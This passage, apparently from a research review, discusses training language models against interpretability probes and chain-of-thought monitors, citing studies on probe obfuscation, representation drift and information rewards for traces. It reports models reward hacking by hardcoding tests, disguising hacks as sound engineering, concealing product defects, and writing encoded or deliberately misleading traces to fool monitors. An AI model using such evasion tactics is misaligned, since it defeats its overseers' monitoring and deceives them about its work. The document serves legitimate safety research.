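Mowshowitz's rule covers probes, which read a model's activations, as well as monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI's experiment and the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic all involved written reasoning, so they don't show whether a reward computed from activations does similar damage. In February 2026 Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reported that it had used probes to train a language model to make fewer false claims, and that the probes still worked afterwards. Other researchers have found that probes for deception can fail after RL that never used them.

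### How Goodfire's probes grade a model

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) chose to reduce hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things as fact, because checking for it takes a lot of work. One long answer can contain dozens of claims, and a grader needs web search to verify them. But a model's activations often carry information about whether a claim is true, even when the model doesn't use that information in its answer. A probe can read it with very little compute.

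The researchers used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google that does not write a separate reasoning trace. They had it answer about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, then picked out the factual claims in its answers and checked them with web search. It labelled nearly 5 million claims and found about 23% of them unsupported.

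The researchers used these labels to train two probes. One finds the words that make up a claim, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination. When that probability is high enough, the model reassesses the claim in a separate context and maintains, corrects or retracts it. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's judgements, grade the model's corrections and retractions. One estimates the chance that a correction fixes the error, and the other estimates the chance that a retraction properly withdraws the claim.

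The reward multiplies the probe's estimate by two scores from the original Gemma model, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. If all three run from 0 to 1, a correction that scores 0.8, 0.9 and 1 receives a reward of 0.72. An illegible correction receives almost no reward, even if the probe's estimate is high.

Training lasted 360 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimated that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

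### What the 58% fall depends on

The trained model hallucinated 58% less often than the original when the probes ran beside it as it wrote and the reward probes chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction or retraction. Prasad and colleagues divide this reduction into three parts.

| Source of the fall | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
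| Corrections inserted into the answer make later claims more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with false claims directly | 13 |

Answers in the training data contained about 15 unsupported claims each. From that baseline, the trained model would make 13 to 14 without the probes, and the complete system would leave about 6. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using probes while the model writes, which Mowshowitz's rule allows. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's summary of the work, reports that inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's unsupported claims by 24.9% through their effect on later claims.

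The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of the hallucinations the probes caught, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

The trained model is unlikely to have reduced its hallucinations simply by becoming vague. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, almost the same as the original's 63.6. Its scores on standard benchmarks were also close to the original's, and the largest drop was two points, on a test of general knowledge. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

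These results are weaker evidence that the model became more accurate, because Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and judged the results. If Gemini consistently mislabelled some kind of false claim as true, the probes could have learned the same error and training could have passed it on to the model. Gemini would then have scored the result as an improvement. The researchers audited samples by hand to guard against this.

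### The frozen copy and the probes after training

During training, Goodfire ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model rather than on the model it was training. The model in training wrote a correction, the frozen copy processed the same text, and the probe read the copy's activations.

Suppose the probe estimates a 0.2 chance that a bad correction fixed the error. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, a change in how that model represents falsehood might raise the estimate for the same words to 0.7, and the model would earn more reward without writing a better correction. If the probe reads a frozen copy instead, the same words always get 0.2, so the model can raise its score only by writing something different.

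The model could still learn to write false corrections that mislead the probe. The scores for legibility and relevance make this harder because they rule out some of the strange text that might fool it. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning the desired behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but they accept that more training might change that.

After training, the researchers ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations and used them to choose among 32 attempts. The model succeeded about as often as when the probes ran on the frozen copy's activations. The hallucination-detecting probes, which never contributed to the reward, also worked well enough on the trained model to catch the 56% reported above.

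Goodfire infers that a model can change its behaviour far more easily than its representations. The test does not quite establish this, because with the frozen copy the model could not gain anything by changing its representations. The test does show that the representations did not drift far enough by accident to spoil the reward probes, at least in the one training run. The company calls the result "only a first data point".

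### The objection to Goodfire's plans

Goodfire sees the hallucination work as a first step. In *Intentional design*, Goodfire's chief scientist compares training to an expensive lottery ticket, because developers cannot foresee how their choices will affect a model. He proposes using interpretability to guide training. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) objected in February that optimization pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

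Goodfire hoped to split each training update into parts with a recognisable meaning and choose which to apply, which is different from penalising a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought. The post that raised the objection left open whether this difference matters. It would matter most if researchers could identify every part of an update. They can't yet, so unwanted changes could still enter through the parts they don't understand.

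Other critics worried about who would use the method. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* suspected that Goodfire meant to sell it to leading AI companies, although researchers need interpretability as a held-out test of alignment. The post's author doubted this, since there are only about five such companies and they could develop it themselves. Another commenter thought companies would use any technique that seemed useful until someone proved it caused obfuscation. If training against a probe appeared to solve reward hacking, they might adopt it without a second detector they could trust.

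The argument resumed in July 2026, when Goodfire announced a private test version of Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents Silico as a platform for understanding, training and debugging models. The announcement described how Silico had reproduced the hallucination work, and people on Twitter soon accused the company of implementing the most forbidden technique.

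Under Mowshowitz's wording, they were right. Under Kokotajlo's version, which allows training on one measure if another stays out of training, whether they were right depends on what else the developer can check. Anyone can look up a claim about a historical figure, so a developer who trains on hallucination probes still has an outside test. Developers have no comparable way to check a model's goals, so the same method would be much riskier with a probe for deception.

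### Pressure without a gradient through the probe

A developer can train on a probe in two quite different ways. Let $h_\theta(y)$ be the activations that a model with weights $\theta$ computes on text $y$, and let $P$ be a probe's score for deception. One way is to add the score to the training loss and differentiate through the probe, which means calculating

$$\nabla_\theta\, P\big(h_\theta(y)\big)$$

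Moving the weights against this gradient lowers the probe's score for the same text. The gradient therefore specifies how to change the activations while the model keeps writing the same words.

The other way is to subtract the score from the reward in RL. If $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, this adds the following term to the policy gradient:

$$-\lambda\, P\big(h_\theta(y)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

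Standard policy gradient methods treat the probe's score as only a number, like the result of a unit test. Training makes the text less likely in proportion to the score, but the score carries no information about which activations would have lowered it. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study by Taufeeque and colleagues of models trained against deception probes, proves that these methods never differentiate through the probe.

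Taufeeque and colleagues call the first kind of pressure direct and the second indirect. But in arguments about traces, direct pressure usually means a reward that depends on what the trace contains. OpenAI's penalty on bad thoughts was direct in that sense but indirect in Taufeeque's, because OpenAI did not differentiate through its monitor. The model still learned to evade the monitor.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) points out that the same can happen with a probe, because any deception the probe misses by chance earns more reward. Even partly evading the probe may earn slightly more reward than not evading it at all, and training can build on that.

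Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about simple uses of interpretability in training language models. He is more hopeful about systems that separate beliefs from desires, as he thinks the human brain does. People feel distress when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so their reward system must respond to their beliefs. But the brain updates beliefs mainly through prediction, so the distress does not directly teach them to believe something more pleasant. Language models lack this separation. A commenter suggested creating it by limiting some updates to selected weights, but nobody knows whether this would work in a competitive model.

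Running the probe on a frozen copy gives Goodfire part of the same protection, because the model being trained cannot earn reward by changing its activations alone. Goodfire says the copy stops gradients from flowing through the probes, but by Taufeeque's argument, ordinary RL would not have sent gradients through them anyway.

It is also uncertain whether leaving out the probe's gradient makes training safer overall. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* expected that differentiating through a probe would defeat only that probe, while RL might teach the model evasions that work against many probes. Another comment pointed out that a reward model is essentially a probe on a network's last layer. Developers have long trained on reward models without obvious harm to interpretability, although they have rarely looked for such harm.

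### When a probe penalty produced honest models

A model can get past a probe in two ways. It can write deceptive text that gets a low score from the probe even when the original model reads it, which Taufeeque and colleagues call an obfuscated policy. Or its representations can change so that the same deception no longer triggers the probe, which they call obfuscated activations. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model protects only against obfuscated activations.

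In the experiments, models could pass a coding task by writing the expected answer into the program, a hack known as hardcoding. Some models with obfuscated policies described the hack as a sensible engineering decision. Others hardcoded the answer in the graded part of the response, then admitted it. By the end of training, responses like these often had lower probe scores than honest ones.

A larger probe penalty and a larger KL penalty for drifting from the original model each made honest models much more likely. The original model would rarely hardcode an answer and would even more rarely write a convoluted justification for doing so, so the KL penalty lowers the reward for both behaviors. An invented example shows why a developer may need both penalties. It uses a probe penalty of 1 and a KL penalty of 0.01 per unit of drift. The honest solution earns slightly less for the task because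 it is longer and the task has a length penalty.

| Response | Task reward | Probe score | Drift | Total with probe penalty only | Total with KL penalty only | Total with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | **0.75** |
| Open hack | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.10 | **0.90** | 0.00 |
| Disguised hack | 1 | 0.05 | 40 | **0.95** | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The probe penalty alone favours the disguised hack, and the KL penalty alone favours the open one. With both, honest work earns the most.

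With large enough penalties, Taufeeque's honest models passed all the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to hack. This was true of all four models in the study, so a developer in a similar position would not have to give up performance for honesty.

The UK AI Security Institute found that a KL penalty made traces less faithful, which seems to conflict with this result. The findings may differ because the institute's models could seldom solve their tasks honestly, whereas Taufeeque's models could reach an honest solution. If the honest solution in the table earned 0.2 for the task instead of 0.9, its total with both penalties would be 0.05, far below the disguised hack's 0.55.

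*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* makes a similar point about training in general. A probe has to be extremely robust if breaking it is the only way for the model to do well, but if the model also has an acceptable way to do well, the probe only has to be harder to break than that alternative is to learn. This may explain Goodfire's success, since a model can easily state what it knows and admit what it doesn't.

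A probe can help without being very accurate. *Steering RL Training* compared ways to prevent reward hacking on programming problems in which the model could access the function that evaluated its work. A penalty based on a probe with about 80% accuracy eliminated reward hacking in every run and did better than a monitor artificially weakened to 90% accuracy. The experimenters suggested that the probe might respond to early signs of a hack. However, other results show that models can learn to evade probes, especially when the reward leaves them no honest way to score well.

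### Drift without any probe penalty

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that probes can fail even when nobody trains against them. They call the cause representation drift, where a model's internal representations change as a side effect of learning new behaviour.

In one environment, a model had to write a Python function and could see the test that would score it. A length penalty made hardcoding the answer the best strategy, and models learned to do it. The researchers then measured how well general deception probes, trained on other kinds of deception, recognised the hack. They used the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

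The general probes' AUC fell from about 0.99 before training to between 0.38 and 0.66 after it. A probe with an AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, because it usually gives the honest response a higher deception score than the deceptive one. Training new general probes on the finished model did not fix this, but a new probe trained on examples of hardcoding had an AUC of 1.00. The model still represented the hack clearly, but no longer in the way it represented other deception.

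Over the same training, the share of responses that endorsed hardcoding as acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. This suggests that the models had come to represent hardcoding as honest. If so, the general probes may have had no representation of deception to detect, but a developer who relied on them would still miss the hacks.

Adding a probe penalty did not make the drift worse. This weakens the case for applying the rule to activations, because the probe stopped working even when it was kept out of training. However, the tasks had accessible honest solutions, and a penalty might do more damage where such solutions are rare, since training would favour any change that lowered the probe's score.

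The drift also limits what a developer can detect afterwards. The new probe worked because the researchers already knew about the hack and had labelled examples of it. A developer looking for an unknown kind of misbehaviour has only general probes, which failed here. Running the old probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the new model's text, as Goodfire did, might recover some of the signal.

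Developers might try to prevent drift by retraining the probe at intervals during RL. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this made little difference to how honest their models became. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* warns that it could do harm, because each new probe trains the model against whatever information the last one missed. Eventually a model might have no representation of deception that any simple probe could read. If the probe stays fixed, a developer has a better chance of training a new one that works after RL.

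### Whether probes are safer to train on than traces

Some researchers who accept training on probes still oppose training on CoT monitors. One reason is that a developer can hold back other probes, trained on different data or attached to different layers, and can train new ones after RL. CoT monitors, by contrast, all read the same text, so if a penalty moves a computation out of the trace and into the activations, none of them can detect it.

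The other reason is that a penalty on the trace damages something human auditors can read and use, while a penalty based on a probe damages activations, which only other software could read. The disguised hacks in *The Obfuscation Atlas* were also fairly easy for a person to spot, because the models explained or excused what they had done.

This second reason is weaker for reasoning models. A probe attached to a frozen copy always gives the same text the same score, so it is in effect another text monitor. If it reads the trace, its penalty makes some traces rarer, as OpenAI's monitor did. A developer could apply the probe only to the output, but the penalty could still spill over into the trace. Goodfire's experiment could not test for this because Gemma writes no trace.

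The evidence so far supports training on a probe only under four conditions:

1. The developer uses the probe's score as a reward and does not differentiate through the probe.
2. The model can earn a high reward honestly without great difficulty.
3. The probe and KL penalties are strong enough to make honest work pay better than a disguised hack.
4. At least one good measure of the same behaviour stays out of training, and its failures overlap little with the probe's.

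An engineer can verify the first condition by reading the code. The second is harder to verify, because developers often don't learn that a task favours cheating until a model has cheated. Verifying the third requires experiments with an independent count of hacks, like OpenAI's honeypot.

### Measures that fail together

The fourth condition is the most important and probably the hardest to meet, because measures that look independent can share blind spots.

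Suppose a model produces 1,000 hacks, and a probe and a held-out measure each catch 900 of them. If their errors are unrelated, the held-out measure misses only about 10 of the 100 hacks that the probe misses. If they tend to miss the same hacks, it might miss 60. In that second case, if a penalty based on the probe eliminated the 900 hacks the probe catches, the held-out measure would catch only 40 of the remaining 100. Its detection rate would fall from 90% to 40%, even though the measure had not changed and nobody had trained against it.

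A developer can estimate this overlap beforehand by running both measures on the same labelled hacks. But the estimate covers only the hacks the developer already knows about, and training may produce others. It also does not show whether the two measures will degrade together, as the general deception probes did in Taufeeque's experiment. To find out, the developer would have to train a small model against one measure and check whether the other degrades too. Even with several independent measures, each one used in training leaves one fewer for checking the result.

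*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the danger to natural selection. Training for capability keeps producing new bad habits, and training against a probe removes the ones it detects. If each round produced 100 bad habits and the probe caught 90%, ten rounds would leave 100 undetected. The post therefore proposes that a company evaluate the model as it was before any training on interpretability, trust the later version no more than the earlier one, and make the earlier version just as widely available.

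This gives the evaluators a model that has not learned to evade their tools. It works best if training on the probe comes last and adds little capability. If the company later trains the model for new tasks, testing the earlier version can't show what the model learned from them.

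## Rewards meant to make reasoning more informative

A ban on rewarding traces also rules out training that could make them more useful to a monitor. Such rewards would belong to the aligned class in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, in which better traces accompany better outputs. Researchers tried several in 2026. The most developed one rewards a model for traces that predict its output. It breaks Mowshowitz's rule because it depends on the trace, but unlike OpenAI's penalty on bad thoughts, it does not reward traces for looking innocent.

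### Mutual information between trace and output

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, which appeared in February 2026, starts from the idea that a trace can help a monitor predict what a model will do only if it carries information about the output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt $X$, a trace $Z$ and an output $O$, it is

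$$I(O;Z\mid X) = H(O\mid X) - H(O\mid X,Z)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. $H(O\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the output for someone who has read only the prompt, and $H(O\mid X,Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains after they have also read the trace.

If a model hacks the tests in half of its attempts at a coding problem and solves the problem honestly in the other half, someone who has read only the prompt has 1 bit of uncertainty about which it will do. Reading the trace may remove all, some or none of that uncertainty.

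| Relation between trace and code | Best guess is right | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Half the traces describe a hack, whatever the code does | 50% | 0 bits |
| The trace matches the code 90% of the time | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| The trace always matches the code | 100% | 1 bit |
| The trace always describes the opposite of what the code does | 100% | 1 bit |

The last row shows that mutual information does not depend on what the reasoning means. A reader who knew that the model always wrote the opposite of what it did could predict its behaviour perfectly, but an ordinary monitor would be wrong every time.

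The paper proves a limit on how much a trace can help a monitor. If $Y$ is the property the monitor looks for, such as whether the code is a hack, then reading the trace $Z$ as well as the prompt $X$ can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$, with information measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). A trace with 0.01 nats of information about hacking beyond what the prompt provides can therefore add at most 14 percentage points, and a trace with none can't improve accuracy.

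To turn this into a reward, the researchers use the 16 attempts that their RL method already samples for each prompt. They compare the probability of an output after its own trace with its average probability after all 16 traces:

$$\hat I_i = \log \pi_\theta(o_i\mid x,z_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right)$$

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other 15. The average is about 0.14, so the estimate is about 1.7 nats. If the answer had a probability of 0.8 after every trace, the estimate would be 0, because its own trace would make no difference. If the trace makes its own answer less likely than the other traces do, the estimate is negative. The researchers divide the estimate by the output's length, scale it and cap it before adding it to the reward.

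Every probability in the formula comes from the model being trained, so the reward doesn't require anyone to label outputs as hacks or a monitor to read the trace. A developer can use it without knowing in advance what misbehaviour to look for, and it doesn't train the model against a particular monitor.

### Results on coding, mathematics and Lean

The researchers tested the reward on three tasks with known flaws. In the coding task, the model could see two of each problem's three tests, and passing those two earned the full reward. In the mathematics task, the checking program accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and the prompt hinted at this. In the Lean task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. It earned the reward if its translation compiled, even if the resulting statement was trivial.

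The main experiments used Qwen models with 7 billion parameters and a monitor that read the prompt and trace but not the output. The researchers added the information reward to the monitor-based reward to test whether the added reward could counteract that pressure.

| Task | Reward | Hacks | Monitor accuracy | Genuine successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task only | 96% | 92% | 3% |
| Coding | Task and monitor | 72% | 28% | 25% |
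| Coding | Task, monitor and information | 12% | 89% | 71% |
| Mathematics | Task only | 99% | 32% | 1% |
| Mathematics | Task and monitor | 97% | 6% | 1% |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor and information | 1% | 94% | 19% |
| Lean | Task only | 85% | 16% | 14% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Lean | Task, monitor and information | 26% | 51% | 23% |

The information reward greatly reduced hacking on all three tasks. The monitor's accuracy is harder to interpret. On mathematics, only 1% of answers were hacks, so a monitor that never flags anything would be right 99% of the time, and the real monitor's 94% accuracy does not show that it would catch the remaining hacks. A monitor that never flags anything would score 88% on coding, almost the same as the real monitor, and 74% on Lean, well above the real monitor's 51%. With the task reward alone, the coding model hacked openly and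 the monitor was already right 92% of the time, so on coding the information reward mainly made the model hack less.

A language model also scored how completely each trace covered the reasoning behind the output, on a scale from 0 to 4. Compared with the monitor-based reward alone, the information reward raised this score from 1.7 to 2.6 on coding and from 1.0 to 2.5 on Lean. On mathematics, both sets of traces scored about 3.3, although 97% of the answers from one set were hacks, compared with 1% from the other. A trace can evidently score highly for completeness even when the answer is unrelated to it.

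A model trained on the correct reward had more genuine successes, with 78% on coding, 24% on mathematics and 34% on Lean. A developer with the correct reward would do better to use it, but the information reward is meant for cases where nobody has noticed the flaw in the reward. The weight on information also needs tuning, because when it was too high, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote very simple traces and often failed to produce working code.

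### Repairing damaged models

Some of the same researchers later turned the information reward into a separate stage of training, with no task reward and no monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to use this stage to repair three kinds of damaged model, then applied it to undamaged ones.

They capped the information reward so that the most informative quarter of the traces for each prompt all earned the same amount, which directs training towards the less informative ones. They also penalised the model for changing which outputs tend to follow a given trace, which discourages it from earning the information reward by giving ordinary sentences a private meaning. The information reward is applied only to the trace tokens and the penalty only to the output tokens.

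One damaged model was a version of gpt-oss-120b trained with a length penalty that shortened its traces. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, as scored by a language model, and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. It recovered 42% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and 24% on competition mathematics. The claim in the paper's summary that the method recovers most or all of the loss is too strong for those last two tests.

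Another was a Qwen model that had learned to evade a monitor on coding tasks. Before the repair, 86% of its solutions were hacks and the monitor caught 1.4% of them. Afterwards, 27% were hacks and the monitor caught 37% of them. Undetected hacks fell from about 85 to 17 per 100 attempts. Genuine successes rose from 11% to 49%, and false alarms stayed rare, at about 4%. Without the penalty on changed outputs, the model hacked less, but it solved only 21% of the problems and the monitor raised false alarms on 20% of honest attempts.

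The third model, again based on gpt-oss-120b, played a customer-support agent for a fictional company. Training documents had led it to conceal product defects, and further documents about a monitor had led it to disguise its reasoning. Before the repair, it denied known defects 56% of the time, and the monitor caught 40% of the denials. After the repair, it denied known defects 25% of the time, with large differences between runs, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials.

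Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where a model keeps its behaviour and becomes open about it, from replacement, where its behaviour changes. On the coding task, most of the gain came from replacement. The damaged model solved 48% of the problems when it wrote code from the repaired model's traces, compared with 12% from its own. The repaired model had learned to write traces that led to correct code, which is a good outcome but different from learning to report its hacks.

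The gains on undamaged models were smaller. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests, then tested how well monitors could predict from part of a trace whether the response would be safe. Balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points across two monitors and three benchmarks. A probe on the model's activations improved by a similar amount, even though the training had not used a probe.

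They also calculated the share of traces with at least one passage that measurably changed the probability of the final answer. For undamaged gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, this share rose from 42% to at most 46%, a change within the statistical uncertainty, while the average trace grew from 71 sentences to as many as 115. A developer would pay for the extra tokens and might gain little.

### Training traces to predict other answers

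A different method rewards a trace for helping a reader predict what the model would do if the question changed. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a cue to a question, similar to the hints in Anthropic's faithfulness experiment, and run the model with and without the cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question and the first model's trace and answer to it, then predicts what the first model answers when the cue is removed.

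A trace does well if it correctly states that the cue changed the answer, and badly if it describes an influence the cue didn't have. When a trace misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it up to ten times to state the cue's influence explicitly. Training then makes traces that pass the simulator's test more likely and traces that fail it less likely.

The simulator is a kind of monitor, but a trace is rewarded only when the simulator correctly predicts what the model answered without the cue, which the researchers already know. The model therefore gains nothing by misleading the simulator. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model benefited when the monitor found no misbehavior.

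The method raised a monitor's score on cues by about 35 points in experiments on models with up to 235 billion parameters, and larger models gained more. The gain was only 2 points on more general changes to a question, such as asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture or replacing "most" with "least". The improvement on cues that favour an answer also did not carry over to cues that argue against one. The models may have learned to acknowledge a familiar kind of influence rather than to report their reasoning more fully in general. It would be risky to assume they would also acknowledge a motive nobody had thought to test.

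*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three other ways to train for monitorability, including RL with a monitor-based reward. All three generally improved monitorability scores, but the gains varied with the model and monitor, and the paper's two measures sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that ordinary RL on verifiable answers, which does not reward traces, can also make them more monitorable early in training, though the effect depends strongly on diverse data that includes instruction-following examples. A fair test of a trace reward should therefore compare it with output-only training on equally good data.

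### Matching the assistant's character

A separate argument for shaping traces, so far only a sketch, concerns the model's motives. Developers train models to answer as an assistant with a stable character. Claude's traces tend to read like that assistant's own thoughts, while traces from OpenAI's models often read like a detached planner's notes on what the assistant should say.

This difference could affect what RL reinforces. If a model helps a user after reasoning from concern for the user, training strengthens that concern along with the helpful answer. If it reaches the same answer by working out what its graders want, training strengthens its ability to predict their wishes. In a situation the graders never anticipated, a model that learned concern for the user might still behave well, while one that learned to predict graders might look for whatever is rewarded. On this view, a developer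 should want the trace and the output to express the same character, and may need to train the trace directly to achieve this.

One reply is that OpenAI's models have a fairly stable character despite their planner-like traces. Claude's character may be more stable, but that could be because Anthropic is better at character training, so the comparison can't show whether trace style matters. A developer could also train the character on outputs alone and hope that it spreads to the traces. That would technically comply with a ban on trace rewards, but if it worked, it would be a strong form of spillover.

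The argument also conflicts with monitoring more sharply than the information reward does. A monitor can treat a kind thought in a trace as evidence of good motives only if training did not put it there for appearance's sake. A model could learn to write in a caring voice while basing its decisions on something else, and the developer would have weakened the best means of noticing. Testing the argument would require training two copies of a model on different styles of trace, with the same rewards for their outputs, and comparing their behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

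### Information about outputs and silence about motives

A trace can carry a lot of information about an output and none about what a monitor needs to know. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves this by splitting the information into two parts:

$$I(O;Z\mid X) = I(Y;Z\mid X) + I(O;Z\mid X,Y)$$

The first part is about the monitored property $Y$, and the second is about everything else in the output. Suppose a trace reveals which of eight equally likely algorithms the code will use, but nothing about whether the code contains a backdoor. The trace carries 3 bits of information about the output and 0 bits about the backdoor. A reward for total information would give this trace the same score as one whose 3 bits include information about the backdoor.

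The reward also gives no credit for revealing anything that stays the same across attempts. If a model hacks every time it gets a certain prompt, there is no uncertainty about whether it will hack, so disclosing the hack in the trace earns no reward. Similarly, a model that favoured one company's products in every answer would gain no reward by explaining its motive. This is a serious gap, because a consistent hidden goal is among the things developers most want traces to reveal.

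The theory also assumes that the monitored property depends only on the prompt and the output. Two models might disclose the same product defect in identical words, one out of honesty and the other because it suspected a test. No information about the output could distinguish them. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis may not apply to monitoring properties of the model itself, such as its awareness of its situation.

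### Ways to game the reward

The simplest way to make a trace predict an output is to copy the output into it. On the Lean task, 53% of traces contained the complete output after training with the information reward, compared with none after training with the correct reward. But the model seemed to use the trace for drafts, some of which it corrected. When the researchers deleted the copied text, the monitor's accuracy hardly changed.

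They also trained gpt-oss-120b for 500 steps with a prompt that explained the reward and how to exploit it. The share of traces that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 26%. With a prompt that mentioned only a reward for predictable answers, it rose to 55%. A judge found deliberate gaming in about 1% of traces. Copying the answer into the trace helps little when the model gives the same answer in all 16 attempts, because that answer is then about equally likely after any of the traces.

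A greater danger is that the model will reason in a private code. The reward is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so a code that only the model can read gets as much reward as plain English. The researchers tested this on simple equations. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for answering correctly while convincing a monitor that it would answer incorrectly, added the information reward, and ran the training five times.

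In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote clear working. In three, it partly fooled the monitor, sometimes by writing mistakes in its trace and ignoring them when it answered. In the remaining run, which used a monitor that tolerated missing steps, it wrote heavily encoded traces that fooled the monitor and had by far the highest information score. But it failed at the equations, so the code was not yet useful. A more capable model might fool the monitor this way and still solve the equations.

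The penalty that Anwar and colleagues added discourages new codes, but it cannot remove a code the model already had when the repair began. Another possible defence is to calculate the information with a different model's probabilities, since that model could not read the code. The February paper suggests this but does not test it. Using a second model would also bring back an outside reader that the model being trained could learn to exploit.

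### From small models to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from short training runs on tasks with a planted flaw, using models far smaller than the ones developers most need to monitor. On the coding task, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 68% of problems on the first attempt without written reasoning and 69% with it. Because the model barely needed its traces, the coding results do not show whether the reward keeps traces readable when a hard task forces the model to reason in writing.

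These rewards could work better or worse as models grow. Hase and Potts found larger gains in larger models, and gpt-oss-120b responded well to the repair. But the information reward is protected from abuse partly because current models cannot reason well in encoded text, and that protection may weaken as models improve. The damage also does not always transfer between models. When Anwar and colleagues repeated the customer-support training on Qwen3-32B, the model learned to deceive but not to disguise its reasoning, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not learn to deceive at all. The researchers say it has not yet been established whether their gains extend to stronger agents whose traces have become uninformative unintentionally.

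### Checking with a measure outside the training

Defenders of the rule can accept all these results and still insist on a held-out measure. A rising information score cannot serve as one, since the most heavily encoded traces scored highest. Anwar and colleagues provide better evidence by using hidden tests to count hacks and a probe that played no part in training. They also found no meaningful increase in gpt-oss-120b's ability to control its traces on request after the repair, once they adjusted for length.

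However, some selection pressure remains. On the coding task, Anwar and colleagues chose their penalty's strength based on how often a monitor caught hacks and raised false alarms during training. They tested the chosen setting on new problems, which guards against a lucky choice but does not make the monitor fully independent. A frontier developer that tried many settings and kept the one with the best monitor scores would apply much more selection pressure.

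The evaluations in *Monitoring Monitorability* could provide a more independent check if a developer chose every setting without them and ran them only at the end. Even then, they would mostly test behaviours that vary from one attempt to the next. Researchers could test whether an information reward uncovers lasting motives by giving a model a harmless hidden goal that affects all its answers, training one copy with the reward and another without it, and comparing how often the two copies mention the goal in their traces.

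## GPT-6 Astra and the loss of monitorability without direct pressure

Another objection is that the rule protects a signal that is fading anyway. The main evidence is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models, although the company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on them. Researchers disagree about the cause and about whether the loss makes the rule more or less important.

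### Controllability before and after Astra

In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and three universities published CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks for measuring CoT controllability. Each task pairs a benchmark question with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of traces that comply. The researchers use this score as a stand-in for the ability to hide misbehaviour, which is harder to test directly because the model would need to have something to hide.

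Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists the 13 models tested, including GPT-5.2, three versions of Claude and DeepSeek R1. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, the scores of current frontier models range from 0.1% to 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI probably didn't count that model as current, since it was a year old by then.

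The same models followed instructions about their final outputs 38% to 69% of the time, according to The Decoder. They often noticed their failures in the trace without being able to correct them. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word, remarked on the mistake and then used it four more times.

Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and more RL both reduced it. One small model's controllability score fell by more than a factor of ten during RL. This was reassuring because it suggested that the training that makes reasoning models capable also makes their traces harder to manipulate. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at the time, but said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

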